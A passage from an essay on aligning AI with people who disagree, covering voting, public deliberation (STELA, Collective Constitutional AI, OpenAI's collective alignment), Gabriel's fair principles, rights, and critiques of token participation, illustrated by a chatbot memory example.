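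A vote may be more useful for setting a threshold than for ranking different harms, but the result still depends on who votes. If Jonas doesn't vote, Maya and her father are tied. If he does vote and two more users side with Maya, her limit wins three votes to two, and Jonas is exposed to the risk he wanted least.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Discussion might change people's rankings before anyone counts them. A father who learns why his daughter fears being watched may move privacy up his list. If people come to see a dispute as a matter of degree, their combined rankings are also less likely to form a cycle. *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* proposes adding structured discussion to the design process, including a step where participants ask who and what the project has left out.

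Google DeepMind researchers tried group discussion in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They asked people from four historically underrepresented groups in the United States to discuss language models' outputs and what the models should do. The researchers concluded that discussing real outputs brought out views that people might not otherwise have put into words. But the project was designed to find out what each community wanted, so it offers little help when two communities want opposite things.

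*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used public input to train a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people add statements and vote on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team turned the statements with wide support into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

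About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the comparison model across nine social categories, and did about as well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that a developer can use public input without making a model worse, although both models are now several generations old.

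The Polis exercise is weaker evidence that public input settles conflicts. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the team looked for statements that both groups supported. One way to do this is to multiply the shares of each group that agree, which stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small group support a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.19 (0.95 × 0.2). A statement with 75% support in both groups has less support overall but scores 0.56.

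The drawback of this approach is that it leaves out the most disputed questions. The groups were split over a statement that put the common good above individual rights and over another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so neither became a principle. But a model still has to answer requests where liberty and the common good conflict. If the constitution doesn't cover such a request, the model's answer will depend on the rest of its training, which the public didn't design.

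In August 2025, OpenAI published a similar exercise called *Collective alignment*. More than 1,000 people around the world judged how models should behave in contentious cases, and OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others. The exercise dealt with some of the disagreements directly, but OpenAI made the final decisions.

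### Fair principles and rights that no majority can override

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that developers should find principles for AI that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, and that they don't need to discover the true morality first. In his view, reasonable moral disagreements will probably never end, and it would be wrong for one group to impose its beliefs on the rest.

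Gabriel discusses three ways to choose principles when people disagree about values. One is to find principles that people already support for different reasons, as a Christian and an atheist might both support human rights. Another, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what rules people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. A third is to combine people's actual views through voting or discussion.

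The veil of ignorance is useful for Jonas because it makes his interests count even if nobody consults him. A manager choosing a memory policy would have to imagine turning out to be Maya, her father or Jonas. The manager would probably look for a way to store less about people who never consented.

People behind the veil might still disagree. Suppose there are 20 people like Maya for every one like Jonas. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people would choose whatever gives the best result on average, so they might accept a 1-in-21 chance of being Jonas in return for better conversations. Rawls thought they would give priority to whoever ends up worst off. The dispute about how much one person's loss should count against many people's gains therefore returns as a dispute about what is fair. Gabriel's approach still has an advantage, since people often accept a decision they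 dislike if they think the procedure was fair, as most voters do after losing an election.

Rights offer firmer protection. Someone who believes in them holds that nobody may do certain things to a person, however many others would benefit. Dinan and colleagues give the example of a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. A utilitarian may accept the harm, while someone who starts from rights may not. Solaiman and colleagues take the second view in their rule against uses that violate rights.

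A right protects Jonas better than a dam does, because a right doesn't depend on how many people share his objection. If he is the only one of 200 people to object, he is 0.5% of the survey, far below any limit that designers have used.

But rights can conflict too. Maya has a strong claim to protection if she is in danger, and her chatbot might detect the danger sooner if it remembered everything, including what she said about Jonas. European human rights law treats a few rights, such as freedom from torture, as absolute, but it allows a government to limit privacy for a good enough reason, if the limit is necessary and in proportion to the aim.

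It is therefore still sometimes necessary to weigh one interest against another, but the test of necessity can settle many cases first. If the chatbot could recognise that Maya is becoming more hopeless without keeping a note about Jonas, the note isn't necessary and the company should delete it. Nobody has to decide whether her safety matters more than his privacy. Someone would have to make that harder choice only if the note did help to protect her. The legal test was written for governments, but a company could apply the same reasoning to its own product.

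Legislatures and courts usually write the list of rights and decide what each one covers, so majorities have some influence over the limits meant to restrain them. Gabriel's argument and the case for rights support each other. Rights are easier to defend if people with very different beliefs have reasons to accept them, and fair procedures are safer for minorities if some outcomes are ruled out. This combination is weakest when people agree on a right in general but disagree about what it requires. For example, Maya and her father both believe in privacy, but he thinks a parent may read a sixteen-year-old's messages.

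### When taking part changes nothing

All the procedures that consult people face the criticism that taking part may change nothing. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn that organisations can use participation to make a decision look legitimate without giving participants any power over it. Participation can also be extractive, with an organisation taking people's knowledge and time and keeping most of the benefit. Hosseini and colleagues cite this work and warn that consultation becomes largely symbolic if communities have no meaningful influence on the design.

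The charge is hard to dismiss, because the company that makes Maya's chatbot could pay teenagers a few dollars to discuss privacy for an hour, quote them in a press release and leave the chatbot's full memory in place. The critics object to consultation that doesn't change who holds power, and they don't think participation can replace democratic government. Three of them, Isaac, Gabriel and Mohamed, also worked on STELA, so they weren't against consulting people.

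One reply is to give participants control over something the developer needs. Birhane and colleagues describe Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that gathered recordings from its community to build speech technology for the Māori language. It kept control of the data, so outside companies couldn't take the recordings and sell products based on them without permission. Because the community could refuse, it had much more power than a survey would have given it. This approach works best when a community is well organised and holds something valuable, and people like Jonas have neither advantage.

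Another reply is that modest influence is better than none if outsiders can check it. Hosseini and colleagues' table lets a reader trace a rule about insurers back to the residents who worried about them, then check whether the finished app follows the rule. A company could publish the same kind of record, with its reasons for each suggestion it turned down. Publishing a long list of requests and no changes would be embarrassing, which would put some weak pressure on the company to make changes.

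More participation isn't always fairer. Long meetings favour people with free time and confidence, and someone working two jobs may prefer that a regulator argue for them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that advocates can represent people who can't take part themselves. Jonas would need an advocate, who could at least ask for the power to block a feature and for a list of the decisions that are still open. If the company has already decided to keep notes about people like him, it should say so before inviting anyone to a meeting about privacy.
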